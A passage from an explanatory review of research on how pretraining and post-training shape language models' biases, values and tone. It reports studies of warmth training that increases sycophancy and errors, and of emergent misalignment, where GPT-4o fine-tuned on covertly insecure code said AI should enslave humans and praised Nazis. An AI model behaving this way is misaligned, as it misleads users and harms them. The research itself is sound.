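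Bias measures taken inside the network may vary less across seeds than measures of the model's output. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) calculated a measure of group bias from a Llama model's internal activity and found a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds. The scales of the two kinds of measure aren't comparable, but the result fits the idea that seeds change what a model says more than how it represents groups.

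A released chat model usually comes from one training run. If two such models differ by 0.1 on a test like these, the random seed alone could explain the difference. Averaging over several runs helps, though three may be too few. The three-seed averages correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

### How a score of zero can hide a bias

Base models usually show little cognitive bias, which seems to suggest that post-training creates it. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that pays more on average. The score was 0.00 for GPT-3's base model and 0.67 for text-davinci-003. It was 0.03 for Mistral 7B's base model and 0.29 for its chat version.

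But as with the questions about international disputes, a score of zero may only mean that the model's answers did not depend on the content. In another of these tests, GPT-3's base model picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

Mistral is a clearer example. To teach its base model the format, the researchers showed it a few answers to unrelated questions, such as whether to choose a white or a black shirt. Its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the chat version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain every low score.

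Pretraining can affect a model's later biases even when the base model has none yet. On the belief-bias test in the first table, the base versions of OLMo and T5 had nearly the same scores, 0.04 and −0.03. After training on Flan, they scored −0.23 and +0.10. Since both learned from the same data, the difference must come mostly from something in the models that the earlier scores didn't capture. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias. It doesn't have to be a hidden opinion or preference, because two networks that give the same answers can still generalize differently from the same examples.

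*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found some evidence of such traces inside base models. It studied misleading cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer. The base models almost never changed their answers because of these cues, but their internal activity weakly indicated which prompts would mislead the chat version. Post-training made this signal three to five times stronger. The trace was clear only for suggested answers, which work like an instruction.

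The same paper notes that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A bias that comes from pretraining may therefore have started in the post-training of an older model.

### Older models and light fine-tuning

T5 dates from 2020 and the first OLMo from 2024, and neither is much like a current chatbot. They differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the effect of the "base model" in this experiment includes all three differences.

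Itzhak and colleagues trained their models more lightly than usual. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices probably kept the models closer to their starting points, which would make pretraining look more influential. Google's fully trained Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status quo bias, while the lighter version averaged 0.19 on each. The large gap between OLMo and T5 on the framing effect also disappears in the fully trained originals, where T5 scores slightly higher. The Llama 2 and Mistral results partly address this objection, since the developers of those models trained all the weights.

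The tests also provide little evidence about politics. In most of them, the model plays a manager making a business decision, and none involves abortion or immigration. Stereotyping is one of the 32 biases, but its average score was close to zero in all four combinations.

### Reward models that favor "Love" or "Freedom"

Reward models provide more direct evidence about values. Christian and colleagues followed up the "Love" and "Freedom" finding by testing ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The models scored one-word answers to 54 versions of the question about the greatest thing ever, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, such as success or freedom) or communion (relationships, such as love or family).

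When ranking answers to the question of what is best, the Llama-based models placed agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The pattern reversed for what is worst, so the models weren't just favoring certain words regardless of the question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect.

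These preferences are relative, because both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, though the gap was larger for Gemma. The Llama-based models' top ten included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models' top ten had five communion words and no agency words.

Developers had built these reward models on chat models, so earlier post-training could have caused the difference. To check, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that two small Gemma and Llama models gave to the words, and found the same pattern in both the chat and base versions. They also compared chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned toward "Freedom" and Gemma toward "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

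They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller when there was more data. The researchers estimate that overcoming the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

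A third model, Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion words more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained even after training on the largest set. Other researchers trained reward models on more than 630,000 pairs and still found a gap between Gemma and Llama, but their method is designed to preserve some of the original model's behavior.

The preference data clearly had an effect, because training made the Gemma-based model score agency words higher and the Llama-based one score communion words higher. But the amount of data needed depends on the two models compared and the value measured, so 100,000 preference pairs isn't a general threshold. The training results come from a single question about the greatest thing ever, and they don't show how much of the difference would carry over to a chat model trained with these rewards.

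### Honesty and kindness after the same feedback

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a larger factorial design to the chat models themselves. The study combined two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two training methods (DPO and PPO). Each model was given a speaker's private rating, from one to five stars, of something like a person's cake, and had to choose what the speaker would say to that person. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to making the listener feel good.

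As expected, training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information, while HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, led to more weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did whichever dataset it was trained on, and the two models' overall profiles didn't converge. The main exception was how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wanted to appear. PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about 0.7 on this measure, where 1 is fully informative.

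Murthy and colleagues suggest that pretraining has a lasting influence, but their starting models were already chat models, so Alibaba's and Meta's post-training could have caused the difference between the models. Every PPO run also used the same reward model, which may have reduced the effect of the datasets.

### Stances, patterns and priorities

These results seem to conflict with those of Bhatia and colleagues, who also used a factorial design. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 on WildChat or Alpaca, and the models' stances followed the SFT data.

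Liu and colleagues found much the same when they trained three base models on identical mixtures of opinions. The sequence of training methods had more effect than the base model on how much a model exaggerated the majority view when it answered directly. A second round of SFT could remove a lean that the first had created. A mixture in which each side supplied 40% to 60% of the opinions was enough to make a model even-handed, whatever its starting point. DPO on a balanced mixture left models close to where they had started.

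The conflict mostly disappears once we separate the different quantities that these experiments measure. SFT data can contain many examples that bear directly on a model's average stance on a topic, such as how often it supports immigration. Flan and Tülu 2 probably contain far fewer examples that bear on anchoring or belief bias, which leaves more room for differences between base models. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because training shifted opinions less on questions that the data didn't cover.

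The bias vectors capture the pattern across many biases, so a dataset can completely change one stance without changing which models look most alike overall. Suppose two base models differ by 0.2 on each of 32 tests, and a dataset changes one score by 0.8. The base models are then about 1.13 apart (the square root of 32 × 0.2²), while the dataset moves a model by only 0.8. The models would still group by base model, even though the dataset had greatly changed the one opinion a user might care about.

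The reward models show relative preferences between values. Two models can take the same stance on a policy but differ in whether they value freedom or family more, just as the Llama-based and Gemma-based models both favored communion words but to different degrees. SFT could therefore make two chat models equally neutral on immigration while differences from pretraining still affect which considerations they mention first. None of these experiments measured all three quantities in the same models, so how often this happens is unknown.

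## Fine-tuning toward one view or tone, and how far the effect spreads

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to be friendlier, or to take a firm position on one subject, usually wants only that change. Several research groups have trained models toward one view or tone, then tested them on topics, languages and tasks absent from the training data. Some effects spread very far, while others stayed close to the training examples, including some that developers wanted to spread.

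### Training toward one side of a cultural disagreement

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism, and each offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. For example, a question about tolerance of uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible.

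The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each end of each dimension, which took 12 training runs per model. All the training questions were multiple-choice. They kept every question about work and family for testing, along with a third of the rest.

The researchers measured default behavior by how often a model chose the trained side without being told to. A question counted toward steerability only if the model took each side when told to. It counted toward recognition only if the model could pick out the answer that matched a description of each side. They also repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree.

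Here are the results for Llama 3.1 on unseen questions. The last column shows a repair described below.

| Questions | Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Cultural | Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Cultural | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Political | Trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
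| Political | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Political | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |

The starting defaults are 50% because the averages combine runs in opposite directions, not because the model was neutral. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

On the work and family questions, the models chose the side they were trained toward 99% of the time, so they had learned more than topic-specific answers. But GPT-4 wrote all the CDEval questions to fit the same six dimensions, so a question about individualism at work is fairly similar to one about individualism at school. Dierking and colleagues limit their claims to the benchmark.

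The effect was weaker when Llama answered in its own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. Fine-tuning moved the default score from 4.00 to 6.09, with 7 being the trained side. When the prompt asked for the opposing side, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, with 7 now being the opposing side. The model still argued for the requested view, but only about half as far from the middle as before. Judged only by its multiple-choice answers, it would seem to have lost this ability almost completely.

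### "Can't" and "won't"

A model might fail to take the opposing side because it can't identify the answer that side would give, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. In a "won't" failure, the model can identify that answer but doesn't follow the instruction to give it. Most failures on the cultural questions were "can't" failures.

The researchers then trained the one-sided Llama models on a single task, recognizing which answer fits a described principle. This restored steerability and mostly preserved the trained default, as the table shows. The default stayed strong in 10 of the 12 runs but fell to 74% and 35% in the other two.

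This repair is promising, but it doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The prompts for the two tasks are worded similarly, so practice on one may directly help with the other. On the political questions, one-sided training raised recognition but lowered steerability, which is hard to explain if steerability depends on recognition. At the start, Llama could also follow both sides on more of the cultural questions than it could recognize both sides on.

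After one-sided training, the models could still argue for the opposing side in free text, and a small amount of further training restored most of what they had lost in multiple choice. The one-sided training probably suppressed the ability without removing it, so "can't" is too strong if it means that the knowledge is gone.

### Raters who disagree, and weaker training

Real raters are rarely unanimous, so Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama with RLHF on preferences in which 25% or 45% of the labels favored the other side. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 1,000), the models chose the majority's side by default on 92% of questions after training on unanimous preferences, 93% after a 75/25 split, and 70% after a 55/45 split.

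The 25% minority had disappeared before the chat model's training began, because the reward models learned which side usually won and scored it higher on at least 83% of unseen questions. In the theory of reward training, even an accurate reward model can lead to an exaggerated majority, but here the reward models themselves exaggerated it. The experiment may overstate the problem, because the researchers reversed labels at random. A real minority might disagree consistently on certain topics, and a reward model could learn that pattern.

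A model can have a strong default without losing much steerability. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it almost always defaulted to the trained side at every β they tried, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer who wants a particular default could therefore use much weaker training and keep most of the model's steerability.

The free-text results complicate this advice. Llama's RLHF models became less steerable in free text as training went on, and those with stronger KL penalties ended up less steerable than those with weaker ones. Their average score for following instructions to take either side was 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000, compared with 6.28 before training. Dierking and colleagues link the loss of steerability to training pressure in general, but in free text that holds for the length of training and not for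 β.

### Setting a target for the mix of stances

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to train on a reward without letting one stance take over. In *stance-distribution matching*, the developer chooses how often each stance should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from that mix. The full objective is:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model − (1/η) × distance from the target mix

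Both distances are KL divergences, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. At the optimum, the penalty changes only how often each stance appears. Answers with the same stance have the same relative probabilities as under ordinary reward training.

If two stances start at 50% each and one has a reward advantage of 0.5, ordinary training at β = 10 would take the favored stance to 99%. With a 50/50 target and η = 1, the optimum is about 61%. Removing the penalty for leaving the starting model would raise this only to about 62%.

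One language model identifies the prompts that raise the chosen issue, and another rates the stance of each answer. Each answer then gets a bonus equal to the log of its stance's target share minus the log of that stance's recent share. If a stance should make up 25% of answers but has recently made up 5%, the bonus is about +1.6. If it has recently made up 50%, the answer gets a penalty of about 0.7.

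The researchers tried this in two training runs. In one, the reward model favored competitive achievement, while the target mix applied to answers about hierarchy. The average probability of the competitive option rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target mix on hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. This drop was proportionally smaller, partly because the reward and the target conflicted on some answers.

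The method controls the mix across all relevant prompts, not for each one. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and always taking the other side on the rest. The targets in these runs also gave neutral answers no share, so they rewarded taking sides. A developer could choose a different target, but the method doesn't help decide what the right mix is. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

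### Political training in English changes answers in other languages

In the cultural experiments, the training and test questions were all in the same language. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two small chat models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on English political statements and tested them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

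The researchers took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from party manifestos and used DPO to train left and right versions of each model. For the left version, the preferred answer agreed with left-leaning statements and disagreed with right-leaning ones. These preferences were reversed for the right version. Agreeing and disagreeing were each the preferred answer half the time, so a model couldn't do well by agreeing with everything.

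On most of the eight policy issues, the models moved in the trained direction in all five languages. Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages after training. Llama 3.1 showed one, on expanding the welfare state, after it was trained toward right-wing views. This suggests that the models don't have separate political opinions for each of these languages.

Training moved the models further to the right than to the left. Weeber and colleagues attribute this to the models already leaning left before training. A model that gives the left-leaning answer 80% of the time can move at most 20 percentage points further left but up to 80 to the right. The larger shift is therefore not evidence that right-leaning views are easier to teach.

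The researchers also had the models write opinionated summaries on four issues, such as privatization versus public ownership. Almost all the models still leaned left in these texts, though the right-trained versions did so least. As with the cultural questions, the effect of training carried over to free text but was weaker than in the training format.

The languages in this experiment are all Western and have plenty of training text, so the result doesn't conflict with Bladon and Bent's finding that prompts in Chinese moved most chat models' answers toward China. The experiment doesn't show whether English has a special role, because Weeber and colleagues trained the models only in English.

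### A warmer tone and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can adjust a model's tone without affecting what it says, as they often assume. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

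The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes on all four tasks, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
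| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for plain questions. The averages reach that range only when the user mentions sadness or a false belief. Still, 7 points is a large side effect for training that was meant to change tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

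In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models to sound cold, using the same conversations with answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they were lower than the warm models' in every condition. So the warm models' extra errors probably came from the warmth, or something that came with it in the rewritten answers, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

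It is less clear that the models learned only warmth. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while rewriting an answer, training on the rewrites would have directly taught the models to soften corrections. The researchers compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals, but if 2% of all the rewrites had this problem, a sample of that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all.

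Telling the models to be warm in a system prompt sometimes made them less accurate too, though the loss was smaller and less consistent than after warmth training. This suggests that the models already associated warmth with going along with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may have learned the association from human text, since people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every model had already been through post-training.

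### Insecure code and unrelated opinions

Training can change a model's stated views even when the data contain no opinions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer contained only code, with an undisclosed security flaw.

The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, including one about gender roles and one about what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

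The 20% rate overstates how often such answers appear in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they produced interesting behavior. On the 48 questions those researchers had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Comparison models trained on secure code didn't give similar answers. Neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the spread depends on the assistant's apparent intent as well as the content. An assistant that secretly gives users harmful code seems malicious, but it can provide the same code for a class and still be helpful.

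The format of the question also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. GPT-4o gave them more often when asked to answer in a code format. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on number sequences from a model told to be evil, and the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples.

This misalignment can also occur in base models, which haven't had earlier post-training. Betley and colleagues trained the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on insecure code, then placed the test questions inside a programming task. The base version gave misaligned answers more often, but one comparison isn't enough to conclude that post-training generally protects against the effect.

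### How common is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models from four families, using two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds than a version trained on secure code. Three others did so with one seed.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open models with 235 and 397 billion parameters, so the apparent contradiction is resolved if large models are more vulnerable to this particular dataset. Smaller models can still be vulnerable, since other researchers have produced the effect in 32-billion-parameter models, including by training them on bad financial advice.

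Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would help prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that coding performance and misalignment developed on different schedules in Qwen2.5-Coder, and concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be a solution. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, they could stop at a checkpoint with no significant misalignment and at least 90% of the coding skill. Their results cover more models, which makes early stopping worth trying. When they fine-tuned models on medical data instead of code, stopping early kept the effect from spreading to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

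*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that retraining a misaligned model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misaligned behavior, even when those answers came from a different field. In the same paper, GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of supervised fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. Some loss of alignment may therefore come from disturbing earlier training, so comparing models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code is more informative than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

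### Character training and written principles

Developers want good behavior to spread as easily as bad behavior sometimes does. In character training, they teach a model a general personality or set of values instead of answers to individual questions. They often start from written principles, such as Anthropic's published constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya and colleagues, 2025) made a version of this method public. The researchers trained three open models toward 11 personas, such as humorous, caring and malevolent. The trained personas held up better than personas set by a system prompt when tested with prompts designed to break them.

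*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared kinds of training data on older Claude models. Examples that closely resembled a test of misbehavior improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test to almost nothing. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. These results support teaching reasons and using broad examples, but they are evidence about Claude's ethical conduct, not about political opinions or tone.

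A later assessment from the same company is more pessimistic. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because a method can work well on one test and still fail in many situations that users create.

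### Why some training spreads and some doesn't

One explanation is that the effect of training spreads when a simple, general rule fits all the examples. "Take the individualist side" fits every example in one of Dierking and colleagues' datasets, and "harm the user" fits every piece of insecure code. When the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, a narrower rule fits just as well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes related work that found training produces a generally misaligned model more easily than one misaligned only on the training task.

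A second explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to act like one of the characters it learned from human text. A model trained on text about many malicious people could produce their other opinions once fine-tuning favors their style of code. This would also explain why models trained to be warmer also agree more, because warmth and agreement often occur together in people. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, this explanation is more a high-level description than a mechanism. It doesn't predict very precisely which opinions will change.

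Their own experiments suggest that similarity to the training prompts matters too. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on bad advice and other narrow data. The more similar the original model's internal representations of a test prompt and the training prompts were, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. Misalignment also generally increased as the model fitted the training data more closely. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none gave an equally close fit with much less misalignment.

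Resemblance to the training data would explain why the effect repeatedly differed between question formats. Llama's cultural defaults, the politically trained models and the insecure-code models all changed most on questions that looked like their training data. Resemblance may also explain why Liu and colleagues found smaller shifts on survey questions that their data didn't cover, while Dierking and colleagues found almost complete transfer. Survey questions about different policies have less in common with each other than questions written to express a single cultural dimension.

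Bad behavior seems to spread further than good behavior partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They count an effect as broad if the model praises Nazis in a few percent of its answers to unrelated questions, because the original model never did. But developers will say that character training failed to generalize if it makes a model more candid in only the same share of unrelated conversations.

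## Direct and indirect tests of bias about groups

In a direct test of group bias, researchers ask a model openly about a group, for example whether it agrees that members of one race are more dangerous than others. In an indirect test, they have the model match words, finish a sentence or choose a job applicant, and infer bias from the pattern across many prompts without asking for its opinion of the group. Chat models usually do well on direct tests, and several papers report that they do much worse on indirect ones. Whether this gap means that post-training only hides prejudice depends a lot on what the indirect tests measure.

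*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses matched pairs of direct and indirect prompts to keep other differences small. One pair uses the words "walkman" and "grenade". The indirect prompt tells the model to write "white" or "black" after each word, using each color once. The direct prompt asks the model to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly it agrees that white is more related to one of the words and black to the other.

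The indirect format comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so the adapted test records which words they pair. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, found that GPT-4 looked unbiased on three standard benchmarks but showed stereotyped associations on this kind of test. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on Bai and colleagues' test help predict a model's decisions. Most papers call the bias found by direct tests "explicit" and the bias found by indirect tests "implicit". Those words suggest conscious and unconscious attitudes in people, and Bai and colleagues warn against reading human psychology into the results.

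### Llama 3 before and after post-training

Sun and colleagues gave 9,232 prompts to the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. The negative items were weapons, words for guilt such as "criminal", and unpleasant adjectives.

| Test | Base | Chat | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with a racist association | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative item | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

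Post-training seems to have reduced direct bias and increased indirect bias. But a model that agreed or disagreed at random would score about 50% on the direct test, so the base model's score of 49.6% is only weak evidence of direct racial bias before post-training.

The indirect result may partly arise because post-training makes many of a model's answers less varied, which could turn a mild lean in the base model into a consistent one. The researchers also used deterministic generation, which always picks the most probable next token. A model that slightly favored one pairing on every prompt would therefore score 100%, so the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% doesn't show how much stronger the association became.

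### Race or color?

A model's associations with "black" and "white" may reflect their meanings as colors rather than bias about racial groups. English has many phrases in which black is bad, such as "black mark", and a model might pair "black" with "revolver" rather than "gelato" because of the objects' colors.

When Sun and colleagues told the chat model to consider black and white purely as colors, its score was 93.6%, almost the same as the original 91.4%. When they replaced the colors with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, which means the model paired the Black-sounding names with negative items less often than the 50% expected by chance. Any other response counts as unbiased, so refusals may account for some of the drop.

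Both results support the objection. Sun and colleagues respond that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for text that might hurt a reader, but the 91.4% figure still doesn't measure how the model treats Black people. The version with names comes closer to measuring this, and it shows no bias against them.

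### The race-blindness explanation

Sun and colleagues accept that the chat model treats the ambiguous words as colors. They argue that post-training made the model cautious about race, but only when it internally represents the topic as race. Post-training also made the model less likely to represent the topic that way when the context is ambiguous, so the caution isn't triggered. They call this race blindness and compare it to people not mentioning race to avoid seeming biased.

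They looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" or "white" from a word-matching prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or color. This technique is called activation patching. Their *race-blind score* is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race":

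| Source of the copied activity | Chat | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| Words described as colors | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially marked names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The chat model processed the ambiguous words almost exactly as it processed colors, and very differently from names. Sun and colleagues conclude from the base model's scores that it represented both meanings. However, its score was almost the same for names, which clearly suggest race, so the technique may just work poorly on the base model.

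In a second check, the models described their own internal activity in words. The chat model's descriptions mentioned race less often than the base model's, by 74% for the indirect prompts and 60% for the direct prompts. Because the chat model is supposed to recognize race in the direct prompts, some of the drop may come from a general tendency to avoid writing about race.

The interventions are better evidence because they change the suspected cause. Sun and colleagues took the 8B chat model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model was doing the word-matching task. The indirect score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting them in the early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as races lowered the score further,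 to 42.4%.

This supports the idea that representing race reduces the stereotyped pairings, although 71.2% is still far above chance. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the paper's example answers describe discrimination, such as Black and white leaders facing different expectations. Training on such text could teach a model to avoid the stereotype without changing how it understands the word "black".

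Race blindness plausibly explains the 70B chat model's behavior, but most of the evidence for it comes from the 8B chat model, which behaved differently. In the direct test, the 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the racist associations, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so it had little of the caution that recognizing race is supposed to trigger.

### Testing for bias every 100 steps

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with DPO and tested them every 100 steps to see how preference training alone affects the two kinds of bias. They used preference data from Anthropic in which harmless answers were preferred.

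Their indirect test gives the model a sentence with two blanks, one linked to a word such as "good" and the other to a word such as "bad". The model fills the blanks from a shuffled list of ten words or names, five from each group. Their direct test gives the model the stereotyped sentence with the groups already filled in, and the model rates how strongly it agrees.

Direct bias fell to almost zero during training, while indirect bias stayed in about the same range. One simple explanation is that pairs of harmful and harmless answers often differ in whether they endorse an insult, but probably seldom in which name goes with which adjective. Zhao and colleagues stopped training when direct bias had nearly disappeared, so longer training might still have changed indirect bias.

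This appears to conflict with the rise that Sun and colleagues found, but their headline result used color words. Zhao and colleagues also tested six large chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on six stereotypes. The table gives the lowest and highest share of stereotyped answers among the six models:

| Stereotype | Indirect test | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women in typical occupations | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.55 |
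| Men with career, women with family | 0.48–0.94 | 0.00–0.38 |
| Disabled people with negative words | 0.49–0.91 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Old people with negative words | 0.45–0.86 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 0.43–0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Black people with negative words | 0.27–0.46 | 0.00–0.01 |

How strong the indirect bias is depends on what chance would produce. A model would give the stereotyped answer 28% of the time if it picked two of the ten names at random, and 50% of the time if it always picked a name from each group, in random order. By either standard, the scores for race show little or no bias against Black people, although Zhao and colleagues describe the indirect bias as strong throughout. The race scores agree with the result for names in *Aligned but Blind* and suggest that the large racial effect in that paper came mainly from the words "black" and "white".

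The associations between gender and occupation are much stronger. The occupations came from US labor statistics and differ greatly in their shares of men and women, so a model could get high scores from accurate knowledge of who does which job. A model could still harm individual applicants if it used those associations to judge them.

The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a higher direct bias score after post-training, which complicates the claim that post-training removes direct bias. Zhao and colleagues report that the base version scored 0.03 on the direct test and about 0.72 on the indirect one. Averaging their results for the chat version gives 0.21 and 0.68. However, the base model may have avoided agreeing for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

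Some indirect tests do show less bias after post-training. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favored their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with instruction or preference training did. Finishing a sentence about "us" is closer to the tasks used in post-training than filling in blanks with names is, which may be why post-training changed the results more on this test.

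### Dialect as a cue to race

Dialect can suggest a speaker's race without any color words or names. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, later published in *Nature* under another title), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched guise method from linguistics. In the original method, people hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character.

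The researchers gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English. In one pair, the first speaker says "I be so happy when I wake up" and the second says "I am so happy". The models then predicted adjectives for each speaker. For comparison, the researchers also asked openly about African Americans. These were the top five adjectives for three of the models:

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Judging a speaker of African American English |
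|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives the models chose for dialect speakers were more negative than any that Americans had used to describe African Americans in psychology studies going back to 1933. The models also assigned these speakers less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted dialect speakers more often and chose the death penalty for them more often in murder cases.

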